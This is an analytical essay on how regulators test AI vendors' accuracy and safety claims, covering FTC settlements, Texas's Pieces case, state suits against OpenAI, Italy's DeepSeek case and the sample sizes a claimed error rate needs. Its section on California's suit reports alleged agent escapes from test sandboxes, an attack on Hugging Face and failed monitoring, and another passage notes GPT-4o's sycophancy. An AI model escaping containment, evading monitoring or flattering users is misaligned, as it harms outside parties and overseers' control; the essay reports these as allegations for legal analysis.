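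The list begins with the test protocol, any changes to it, and the reasons for the chosen methods and metrics. A protocol written in advance defines what will count as success. Without one, a vendor can wait for the results and pick the most favorable metric. Using the table above, a vendor could report that its tool was 75% accurate, that 93% of the texts it flagged were AI-written, or that it cleared 96% of human texts. All three figures would be correct, but none would show that the tool missed almost half of the AI-written texts.

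Workado must also keep the test data, so that someone else can repeat the test and check the labels. The correct labels for AI detection are known, because whoever assembled the data knows which texts came from a chatbot. Deciding whether an answer contains a hallucination often takes judgement, so an examiner would want to see which doubtful answers the graders had accepted.

A description of the data comes next, covering its sources, the classes the test sorts items into, and the share of items in each class. Changing these shares can change the accuracy figure even if the product stays the same. For example, the accuracy of the detector in the table would rise to about 92% if 90% of the texts were human-written, and fall to about 57% if 90% were AI-written.

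Another kind of record covers how the company processed the test data and how this compared with its processing of the training data. Processing can leave clues unrelated to the task. If somebody copied the human-written abstracts from PDF files, with a line break after every few words, and saved the chatbot's abstracts without line breaks, a detector could score almost perfectly by looking for line breaks. It would then fail on text that a customer pastes into a web form.

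The company must document what it did to keep training data out of the test data. A model may do well on a text it has already seen because it has memorised the answer, and its score would not predict how it handles new text. The FTC accepts that the Norwegian students kept their training and test data separate. Vendors that build on someone else's language model may find this harder, because they often don't know what data the developer trained it on, and that data could include a public benchmark.

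Workado must then record why the test data is sufficient and appropriate for the product's expected uses. Writing this record would have exposed the problem, because Workado would have struggled to explain why research abstracts were a suitable test for marketing copy. The students' academic test may have been otherwise sound, with a clear protocol and clean data, but it would still have provided little evidence of accuracy on marketing copy.

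Finally, the company must keep its statistical analyses, including preliminary ones and "confusion matrices" (tables like the one above). Preliminary analyses can show whether the advertised figure was typical or the best of several attempts. A reader can calculate the detection rate and the false positive rate from a confusion matrix.

For five years after Workado last makes a claim, the order also requires it to keep any test, study or complaint in its possession that contradicts the claim or casts doubt on it. A vendor under such an order could not advertise the best of five tests and delete the others.

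### Independent testing and the duty to publish

The FTC invited public comments on the settlement before making it final. EPIC (2025) supported it but wanted Workado to submit its algorithms to independent testing, arguing that ordinary customers can't check accuracy claims and that the company had shown it couldn't be trusted to check its own. EPIC cited a sepsis predictor that Epic, a large and unrelated supplier of hospital software, had advertised as 76–83% accurate. A later study of 27,000 patients found accuracy closer to 63%, and the system missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis.

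The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, also asked the FTC to require independent testing and to require Workado to disclose on its website how well its detectors work. The FTC declined both groups' requests. It agreed that evidence "can include independent testing" but considered the existing terms adequate because they already barred unsupported claims and required Workado to keep its evidence.

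Requiring independent figures would not have prevented this claim. Workado relied on public figures from outsiders with no stake in its sales, but it used the wrong ones. An independent laboratory testing the finished product on marketing copy would have caught the error, but so would a competent employee. The case for outside testing is stronger when the result depends on judgement, as in grading hallucinations, or when the vendor has misreported results before.

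The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), a notice from May 2025, described a provision requiring Workado to post a statement about its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The provision is missing from the final order and also from the proposed version, the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) as released in April, before anyone had commented, so the comments don't explain its absence. Both versions refer to a provision titled "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence", which neither contains. The FTC has given no explanation, but the most likely one is that an earlier draft included the duty and the FTC removed it without updating its summary.

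Workado must give the FTC its test records within 10 days of a request, but customers have no right to see them. A buyer deciding whether to trust the detector would still see only the advertised accuracy figure, with the added assurance that a regulator could check it.

### Pieces Technologies and the rate of 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. Doctors and nurses use the summaries when they hand patients over to the next shift, and case managers use them to plan discharges. In August 2023 the company announced that the software had written more than a million summaries in seven months, covering over 72,000 patients, with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1% (Pieces Technologies, 2023). The company guaranteed the rate in its contracts, and its chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, said it was on track for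 less than one error in a million summaries.

Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that the company later advertised a severe hallucination rate below 1 per 100,000 and a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001%. The two limits are equal, and are a hundredth of the 2023 figure of 0.1%. In a million summaries, the later limit would allow up to ten severe hallucinations, compared with up to 1,000 under the earlier one.

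The product may have improved that much; Amarasingham had said the error rate was falling rapidly. But the bullet points at the top of the company's 2023 announcement gave the rate ambiguously, as "<.001" with no unit. Read as a proportion, that is 0.1%, which matches the text below it. Read as a percentage, it is 1 in 100,000. There is no evidence that the later figure came from this confusion, but a definition next to the number would have ruled it out.

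A hospital would also have needed a definition to know whether Pieces counted errors per summary or per statement, since a summary contains many statements. The rate covered only "severe" errors, so the total rate must have been at least as high and could have been much higher. The 2023 announcement also credited the low rate partly to "human-in-the-loop supervision", in which people oversee the system's work. The figure may therefore describe summaries that people had already corrected, which would make it more informative about the service as a whole than about the software.

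On 18 September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act with a company whose generative AI product had been used by at least four major Texas hospitals. According to Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024), it was the first settlement about generative AI that any attorney general had reached under a state consumer protection law. Paxton's office alleged that the company's metrics "were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals". It qualified both claims and published no measured rate of its own to compare with the company's.

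Pieces denied any wrongdoing. In a statement quoted in The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the company said it had "accurately set forth its hallucination rate" and accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement, which dealt with hallucination rates and did not mention the safety of Pieces' products. It also said the industry had no common system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by risk.

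Without a common system for grading errors, two careful graders could disagree about which ones are severe. That helps Pieces against the charge that its number was wrong, but less against the charge that it misled hospitals. A hospital that reads "severe hallucination" without a definition will supply its own, so the lack of a standard gives the company more reason to publish the definition it used.

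The settlement carried no financial penalty. If Pieces advertises a metric, it must either clearly disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor to measure the product's performance and keep its marketing consistent with the findings. Pieces must also give customers documents describing the data or models behind the product, its intended uses and its known limitations, and warn them about misuses that make errors more likely. The terms last five years, but Pieces can ask the state to end them after one.

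Unlike the Workado order, these disclosure terms put the method in front of the buyer. For example, a vendor might have to write, "Fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contained a false statement that could cause serious harm. Two doctors checked 5,000 summaries." A hospital would then ask how checking 5,000 summaries could establish a rate of 1 in 100,000, which it could not ask if it saw only the rate. But the terms don't require the evidence to be good, and a busy purchasing department may not read the disclosure.

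### Missing tests in other FTC cases

IntelliVision sold facial recognition software, which other companies built into products such as home security systems. It advertised "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that IntelliVision had no tests to support this. The company had sent its algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body that tests facial recognition systems. The public results were evidence against the claim, because error rates differed by sex and region of birth. IntelliVision had also told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market. In December 2023, however, it was outside NIST's top 100 for avoiding false non-matches, which occur when software fails to match two images of the same person.

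IntelliVision had done some testing of its anti-spoofing feature, which is meant to stop someone from unlocking a door by holding up a photograph. The FTC considered this testing insufficient to support the unqualified promise that the system "cannot be fooled by a photo or video image". IntelliVision also had not tested whether the feature worked equally well for different groups of people. It claimed to have trained the software on "millions of faces", but it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them.

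Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chairman, voted for the case but worried about how people might read it. In his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he declined to decide what "bias" means, which he considered open to philosophical and political dispute. It could mean unequal error rates, for example, or depend on a developer's intentions. But because IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, he thought the company had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates across groups.

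By Ferguson's reasoning, a vendor that advertises a low hallucination rate without saying whether the rate counts false statements or unsupported ones would need evidence for both.

According to the FTC's announcement, the proposed settlement bars IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy, bias or spoofing without "competent and reliable testing". This is narrower than the Workado standard, which also allows analyses, research and other expert evidence.

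Evolv Technologies makes walk-through weapons scanners for schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had advertised the scanners as detecting all weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In October 2022 a student carried a seven-inch knife past a school's scanner and stabbed another student with it. The school then raised the scanner's sensitivity, which led to what the FTC called "a 50% false alarm rate". That could mean half of alarms or half of screenings. To support both claims, Evolv would have needed a test that counted missed weapons and false alarms at the same setting. A guardrail vendor would have the same gap in its evidence if it quoted a detection rate from a strict setting and a false positive rate from a lenient one.

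Evolv had an outside report from the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, which it advertised as validation by a "fully independent third party". The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the FTC's allegation that Evolv helped design the test, worked with the center to remove negative findings, and sponsored lunches at its conferences. A buyer who is told that a test was independent should still ask who designed it and who could edit the report.

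A federal court approved the settlement in December 2024. The order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) let certain schools cancel their contracts. It excluded schools that had first tried the scanners in a pilot of at least 30 days, or that had bought more of them after 45 days of use, presumably because those schools had seen how the scanners performed. Evolv said, in SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, that the FTC had challenged its past marketing language and not the "core efficacy" of its products. That reading is generous, since the complaint was about missed knives, but the order contains no finding that the scanners don't work.

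DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a chatbot that drafted legal documents, which it called a robot lawyer. The FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's, and that it had not hired any lawyers. DoNotPay could have tested this by giving the same tasks to the chatbot and to practising lawyers, then asking other lawyers to grade the results without knowing who had written them. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

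### Users' impressions as evidence

When the National Advertising Division objects to productivity claims based on users' impressions, the company has usually measured something other than what it claimed. In a 2025 decision, the division examined an advertisement for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, based on a survey in which most users said the product had made them more productive. It found that the survey showed perceived productivity and did not support an objective productivity claim. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

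Users' impressions are even weaker evidence that a product prevents hallucinations than that it saves time. A lawyer can at least feel whether a task went faster, but she will count only the false citations she notices. A product whose errors are hard to spot would therefore do better in a survey than one whose errors are obvious. If 90% of lawyers reported fewer hallucinations, a vendor could honestly advertise that result, but it could not use the survey to claim that the product hallucinates less.

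Fleischaker also mentions that the division's cases have involved advertising features before their release and demonstrations that imply a level of performance the AI can't deliver consistently. A video of a guardrail blocking five attacks in a row would be such a demonstration if the vendor had chosen those five from fifty attempts. The division's decisions are public, and regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers cite them.

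### The reversal of the Rytr order

In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its consent order against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant that could generate customer reviews, a year after making the order final. The FTC had alleged in 2024 that the tool filled these reviews with specific details the user had never supplied, giving users the means to deceive shoppers. The order banned Rytr from offering a service that writes reviews. Ferguson had dissented from the case, and under his chairmanship the FTC concluded that the complaint did not establish a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. It acted in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which had directed the agency to review such orders.

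The reversal has little bearing on accuracy claims, because the FTC's complaint concerned what customers might do with Rytr's product, not any exaggeration of how well it worked. The FTC finalised the Workado order by a vote of 3–0 under the same chairman, four months before the reversal. Fleischaker counts more than a dozen FTC cases in 2025 against companies that allegedly exaggerated or invented AI capabilities. The FTC's current leadership appears to distinguish restricting what an AI tool may do from policing what its seller says about it.

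### What a settlement establishes

A settlement records what a regulator alleged and what the company agreed to do. In the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, gave up its right to challenge the order in court, and waived the requirement that the FTC's decision contain findings of fact. The FTC can issue a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, which is a lower standard than proof. A judge signed the Evolv order, but the two sides had already agreed on its terms, and nobody had cross-examined a witness about the scanners.

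Companies also settle for reasons unrelated to guilt. Evolv said the agreement allowed it to "move forward without distraction". Pieces described its settlement as a chance to discuss clinical AI regulation with the state in good faith. A small vendor facing years of legal costs might accept terms like Workado's even if it believed its tests were adequate, especially when there is no fine.

Outsiders can compare Workado's and IntelliVision's advertisements with test data, because the Norwegian students published the results that the FTC used against Workado, and NIST published IntelliVision's. For Pieces, the public has only the company's figure and an attorney general's statement that it was "likely inaccurate", with no test results from either. Neither the case nor the absence of a penalty proves whether the product hallucinated more often than advertised.

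The settlement terms bind only the company that signs them. Other vendors can use them as a guide to what a regulator would ask for, but they do not establish how large a test must be or how closely it must match real use. A court could rule on those questions if a vendor contested a case, but all five companies accused of making unsupported claims settled.

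## Cases on general safety assurances and missing warnings

A regulator knows roughly what to measure when a vendor advertises a figure such as Workado's 98.3%, but not when the vendor just calls its product "safe". A court must first decide what the assurance conveyed to the people who saw it, and then whether that message was false or unsupported. In 2026 Florida, California and eight other states sued OpenAI over assurances of this kind. None of the cases has gone to trial.

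Suppose a chatbot described as "safe" gives a teenager dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000. If parents took "safe" to mean that this never happens, the claim is false. If they took it to mean that the company had built and tested protections, the claim could be true, and test records would be the evidence for it. They might also have taken it to mean safer than searching the web alone, which would require evidence comparing the two. Ferguson argued in the IntelliVision case that a company using an undefined word must support every reasonable interpretation of it. But that was one commissioner's opinion about the word "bias", and it does not bind a state court.

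### Florida's case

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The complaint quotes OpenAI's LinkedIn post that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", its website's description of safety as "core to our mission", and Altman's promotion of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It also reproduces advertisements that showed ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business. Florida says the advertisements never mentioned that ChatGPT can be wrong or hallucinate. Anyone can check the published marketing, but Florida's claim that it conveyed that ChatGPT is safe and reliable for almost anything is an allegation.

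To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, Florida cites a 2025 study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news in about 45% of answers. It also cites fines on lawyers whose court filings included invented cases, including a $10,000 fine in California. Finally, it cites a medical study in which people who used AI to diagnose themselves did no better than people who didn't. Two users in that study described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

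This evidence would refute a claim that ChatGPT is always right. It is weaker against the farm advertisement, which may have conveyed only that ChatGPT can draw planting maps and keep records. The 45% figure covers several companies' assistants answering questions about the news, so it gives no error rate for ChatGPT on a farmer's accounts.

The evidence about teenagers is more serious but also older. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, which Florida alleges helped him plan his death. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers and obtained plans for drug use and extreme diets from ChatGPT. They published their results in August 2025, and OpenAI introduced parental controls a month later. The LinkedIn post was still online in June 2026, by which time the product had changed, so a court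 would also want tests of the later version.

Such a test could check the words "by default". Florida points out that a child's account need not be linked to a parent's, and that parents get alerts only if they link the two, and then only in limited situations. A parent could reasonably read "by default" as "without my doing anything". OpenAI could reply that the phrase refers to other protections that work without a parent's involvement, such as its tool for predicting a user's age. A tester could open an account as a 15-year-old, leave it unlinked, record which safeguards are on, and see whether they still work in long chats, where safeguards can weaken.

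Florida also alleges that OpenAI rushed its tests of GPT-4o, the model it says Raine used. It says OpenAI moved the launch up to beat Google by a day and cut months of testing to one week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. The team that checks models for catastrophic risks later described the process as "squeezed". Of all Florida's allegations, these bear most directly on substantiation, because they concern the evidence OpenAI held when it released the product. But a week is enough for some tests, and the court would need the test plan and results to judge whether it was enough here. Florida's account relies heavily on press reports, which OpenAI's own records may confirm or contradict.

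Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them, and to impose penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, plus damages. According to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit'*, OpenAI said it was adding safeguards for minors, including age prediction and tools for parents. These safeguards may improve the product, but they don't settle whether OpenAI's earlier statements were accurate.

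The case spent part of the summer in federal court until a judge returned it to state court, Dickerson (2026) reported in September in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Two weeks later, Uthmeier asked for a temporary order that goes well beyond advertising. It would bar OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

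### Eight more states, and Arizona's five counts

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits in their own state courts. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, summarises the five counts in Arizona's suit. Three allege deception and two allege unfairness, and each would need different evidence.

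Arizona accuses OpenAI of making false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and its App Store ratings. Human oversight is probably the easiest to check. If OpenAI said that people review certain conversations, its staffing records and logs should show whether they did. An age rating describes the content a user can expect, so a tester could compare ChatGPT's answers with the rating's definition. The court would first have to settle what parents understood by "suitable for teenagers" before that claim could be checked.

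The state also alleges that OpenAI concealed "dark patterns", meaning design features that steer users against their own interests. Its examples are ChatGPT's humanlike manner and its sycophancy, or tendency to agree with the user. OpenAI admitted in April 2025 that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The admission establishes that the fault existed, but it doesn't prove Arizona's allegation that the company wanted users to become dependent. Much stronger evidence would be internal experiments showing that agreeable answers kept people chatting longer, along with proof that OpenAI kept the answers for that reason.

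The remaining deception count concerns OpenAI's sandboxes, the closed environments where it tests unreleased models. Arizona alleges that OpenAI failed to secure them, that its AI agents hacked outsiders as a result, and that the company hid this from consumers. The difficulty is showing that this information was material to consumers. A student choosing a chatbot for homework may not care how OpenAI isolates its research models, but a business giving an OpenAI agent access to its computers probably would.

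In its unfairness counts, Arizona alleges that the company released a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age checks, and that the product gives "unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate" advice on medicine, law and accounting. A practice can be unfair even if the company describes it truthfully, so more careful advertising would not address these counts. Arizona would still have to prove that the advice is often inaccurate, preferably with an error rate for each subject.

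Zweifel-Keegan describes the evidence the states have shared so far, such as chat logs and whistleblower accounts, as limited. A genuine chat log proves that ChatGPT gave one person a particular answer, which is enough to refute a promise that it never gives such answers. To test a promise that it rarely gives them, the states would need a sample of ordinary conversations, which OpenAI holds.

Arkansas also alleges negligence, public nuisance and defective design. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants $10,000 per violation and a pause on testing advanced models. Montana relies partly on its privacy law, alleging that OpenAI collected minors' data and precise locations without consent. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. It emphasises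 older residents because harm to them can increase the penalties. Across the eight suits, the states seek civil penalties, deletion of data, and injunctions that could halt testing of advanced models until OpenAI meets specified safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to do so, according to AP's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). The suits are at an early stage. Because the states filed separately to go before local juries, eight juries could interpret the same sentence about safety differently.

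### California and the promise of secure testing

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over what it had told the public about its testing. The suit follows an undisputed incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the website from which Workado took its detector. OpenAI has publicly reported the incident.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured people that it monitored its models closely and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. California calls those assurances misleading. It alleges that an attack involving hundreds of agents lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs of escapes. According to the state, OpenAI says it learned of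 the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

California also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. To interpret that number, a court would need to know what counts as losing control and how many tests OpenAI ran. Eighty break-ins would be far worse than eighty cases of an agent continuing to work after being told to stop. For a promise of constant monitoring, the total matters less than how long OpenAI took to notice an incident. If hundreds of agents attacked another company for two days and OpenAI found out from the victim, its monitoring failed in the situation it was meant for.

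These assurances are easier to test than a claim that a product is "safe", because they describe what the company does. Logs would show who was watching which test, and engineers' reports would show what the engineers knew about the sandbox. The dates of these records would also matter, because if staff had recorded escapes in June while OpenAI was still telling customers that its sandboxes were secure, the company would have been repeating a claim that its own evidence contradicted.

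California is asking for civil penalties, an injunction and abatement (an order to remove a public nuisance). OpenAI said it has improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). The two sides already disagree over records. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with published information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

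### The FTC's demand for safeguard records and advertising

The FTC is also investigating. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported on 30 September that the agency had confirmed an inquiry it opened in the summer. On 14 October, the day of the eight state suits, the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the demands concern potential consumer protection violations. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

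The contents of the demands are less certain, because the description comes from one unnamed source, quoted by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. According to that source, each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The agency also plans to make executives testify and to send demands to third-party AI organisations.

It makes sense for the FTC to ask for safeguard records and marketing together, because under the substantiation rule it has to compare a company's claims with the evidence the company had when it made them. If a company advertises that it tests every model for dangerous advice before release, an earlier test report would support the claim, while an email postponing the tests would contradict it. Later incident records would help show whether the company kept making the claim after it had reason to doubt it.

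Security incident records can prove that safeguards failed, but a failure isn't deceptive unless the company told customers something inconsistent with it. Advertisements contain the company's promises but not its reasons for making them, so each set of documents is incomplete without the other. Outside testers may also still have unfavourable findings that a company left out of its publicity, an omission the FTC alleged in the Evolv case.

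The same comparison would apply to a small guardrail vendor. Its engineers may log attacks that got through while its marketing staff write "blocks prompt attacks" on the website, without either group reading the other's work.

### Italy's case over missing warnings

A company can also mislead people by leaving something out. In June 2025 the Italian competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek. It suspected that DeepSeek had failed to warn users clearly, immediately and intelligibly that its chatbot could hallucinate, which the authority defined as producing inaccurate, misleading or invented information. Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, it can be misleading to omit information that an average consumer needs for an informed decision, or to present it unclearly.

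A case about warnings needs much less technical evidence than a dispute over an accuracy figure. The authority had to check whether DeepSeek's chatbot showed a warning about hallucinations, where the warning appeared, and whether an ordinary Italian user would notice and understand it. It could do most of this from screenshots. The authority did not have to measure how often the chatbot hallucinates, since every chatbot does so sometimes.

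In January 2026 the authority announced that it had closed the case after accepting binding commitments from DeepSeek to make its warnings about hallucinations clearer, more immediate and easier to understand. It did not find that DeepSeek had broken the law. If the company breaks its commitments, the authority can fine it up to €10 million and reopen the case.

A clear warning that a chatbot can make mistakes doesn't tell users how often it does. The warning is equally true of a system that errs once in ten answers and one that errs once in a million, so users know to check the answers but not how carefully. Guardrail vendors have even more reason to warn customers about the errors their products miss, because customers buy guardrails to deal with errors.

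Florida's suit also includes a failure-to-warn claim, which alleges that OpenAI never told users that ChatGPT might volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence. The claim falls under product liability law, so Florida has to show that ChatGPT is a product, that it was unreasonably dangerous, and that the missing warning caused harm. In private suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company isn't liable for criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Even if the courts agree, Florida could still argue that the missing warning was deceptive, because the state's consumer protection law covers services and applies to omissions.

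### Opinion and published limitations as a defence

A company in OpenAI's position could argue that a general assurance is only an opinion, and that its published limitations correct any misunderstanding. "Safety is core to our mission" states a priority, and no test could prove it false. Most adults know that chatbots make mistakes, just as they know that a safe car can crash, and ChatGPT has long displayed a notice that it can make mistakes. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI also acknowledged that unsafe requests could lead the model to give advice on committing crimes. Florida now quotes that passage as proof that OpenAI knew of the danger. If regulators use a company's disclosures against it, other companies may publish less, and buyers would be worse off.

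Calling a statement an opinion does not always protect it, though the concern about candour is real. In *Omnicare* (2015), a securities case, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead investors if it omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect. Consumer protection law is separate, but the reasoning carries over fairly well. A company that calls its chatbot safe for teenagers implies that it has looked into the matter, so calling the claim an opinion would be a poor defence if the company had done no serious testing.

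Published limitations help only if they reach the people who saw the assurance and describe the risk in question. A parent who reads a LinkedIn post is unlikely to open a technical report written for engineers. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes suggests wrong dates or bad arithmetic, and would not prepare that parent for one that discusses methods of suicide with a child. A company can publish its limitations without creating evidence of deception, as long as its advertisements are consistent with them. Florida's quotation from the GPT-4 report matters only because, in the state's view, OpenAI told people something else in its marketing.

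The defence is therefore strongest for the mission statement, and it may also work for the farm advertisement if ChatGPT can usually do the tasks shown. It is much weaker for statements about human oversight, testing before release, secure sandboxes and default protections for teenagers, all of which a court can compare with records. It is harder to say whether the defence covers Altman's phrase "Ph.D. level experts". High scores on difficult exams would support the phrase if customers took it to describe the hardest questions ChatGPT can answer. They would not be enough if customers also expected ChatGPT to be as reliable as a human expert, who doesn't normally invent sources.

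## How much testing a claimed rate needs

A claimed rate starts with someone examining a number of outputs and counting how many contain errors. Buyers can check the rate with simple arithmetic if they know how many outputs were examined, what the graders counted as one item, and how often the graders were wrong.

### When a test finds no errors

Suppose a vendor's doctors check 5,000 AI-drafted summaries and find no severe hallucinations. The true rate may still be above zero. Surgeons face the same problem when a new operation has gone well every time so far, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) sets out the standard answer for them.

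If the true error rate is p, a single summary is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent summaries are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A high error rate makes a clean run unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

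p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch and colleagues take from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. For 5,000 clean summaries, the bound is 3/5,000, or about 1 in 1,700. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. A product that averaged one severe error in 10,000 summaries would have a 61% chance of making none in 5,000.

The same rule gives the number of error-free checks needed to support a claimed rate p, which is n = 3/p. Pieces claimed a severe hallucination rate "below 1 in 100,000", so supporting it would take 300,000 reviewed summaries without one such error. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact figure as 299,572. If the reviewers find one error, the requirement rises to about 474,000, and if they find two, to about 630,000. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), showing a failure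 rate of one in a billion by sampling alone takes three billion runs without a failure.

A buyer can do this calculation before looking at any results. *RubricWorld* (2026), a paper on AI graders, marks a claim "unsupported" if the sample is too small for even a perfect score to establish it. A claimed rate of 1 in 100,000 based on 5,000 summaries would fail this test.

Small tests are still good evidence about common failures, as Kaur argues against critics who think safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. If a guardrail let through 1% of harmful prompts, it would have only a 0.5% chance of stopping 520 in a row. If it let through 0.1%, the chance would be 59%, so the same result is weak evidence against a failure rate that low. Claims to beat a competitor need even more data. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts per product to have an 80% chance of detecting that one fails half as often as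 the other, at 0.5% against 1%.

### Reviewers who miss errors

The rule of three assumes that reviewers catch every error. When a study reports "zero events", *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, as well as how many patients they studied.

Vets have worked out how to allow for missed cases, because they have to certify herds as free of disease with tests that miss some infected animals. In a review of methods for doing this in cattle, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) give the chance of catching at least one case as 1 − (1 − p × s)ⁿ, where p is the share of animals infected, s is the share of cases the test detects, and n is the number of animals tested. People reviewing AI output likewise see an error rate of p × s instead of the true rate p. If they catch half the errors, a true rate of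 1 in 100,000 looks to them like 1 in 200,000, and the number of clean checks needed doubles.

| Claimed rate | Clean checks if reviewers catch every error | If they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 600 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 |

Reviewers miss some errors. In a trial described in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft recorded a splint that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from the draft removed the splint, and the least experienced left it in. One error is far too few to estimate a catch rate, so a vendor would have to plant known errors among the outputs and count how many its reviewers find. Omissions may need a separate count because a reader has to notice something that isn't there, as *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking,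 points out.

Having one person review more outputs takes less reading than adding a second reviewer. Two people who each independently catch half the errors catch 75% between them. That cuts the requirement to 400,000 outputs, but both people have to read each one, which makes 800,000 readings. If they tend to overlook the same errors, the second reviewer helps even less.

### Sentences, notes and prompts

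Suppose 1.5% of the sentences in a vendor's medical notes contain an error, and each note has 50 sentences. If errors occur independently, the probability that a note has no errors is 0.985⁵⁰, or 47%, so 53% of notes contain at least one error. The vendor can therefore advertise "98.5% accurate" while more than half its notes need correcting.

Converting a per-sentence error rate to a per-note rate depends on how the errors are distributed across notes. There are 0.75 errors per note on average. If no note has more than one, 75% of notes are affected. If errors come in batches of five, for example because the model has confused two patients, the share drops to 15%. A vendor that has only counted sentences therefore can't work out its rate per note, but it can go back to the same data and count the notes with errors.

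The choice of unit can also inflate a sample. Suppose reviewers find no errors in 6,000 notes that average 50 sentences each. If errors are independent, those 300,000 sentences support a claim of at most 1 error per 100,000 sentences. The bound for notes is only 3/6,000, or 1 in 2,000. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The studies covered different tasks, but a change of unit alone could produce most of that spread.

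Safety tests have the same problem with prompts and responses. Kaur takes an example from the model card (a published technical summary) for Anthropic's Claude 2. Out of 328 harmful prompts, four drew at least one response that the graders judged worse than a standard refusal, a rate of 1.2%. Users would want the rate per response, since responses are what they receive. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of bad ones. The rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts drew one bad response, to 1.2%, if each drew five.

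### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

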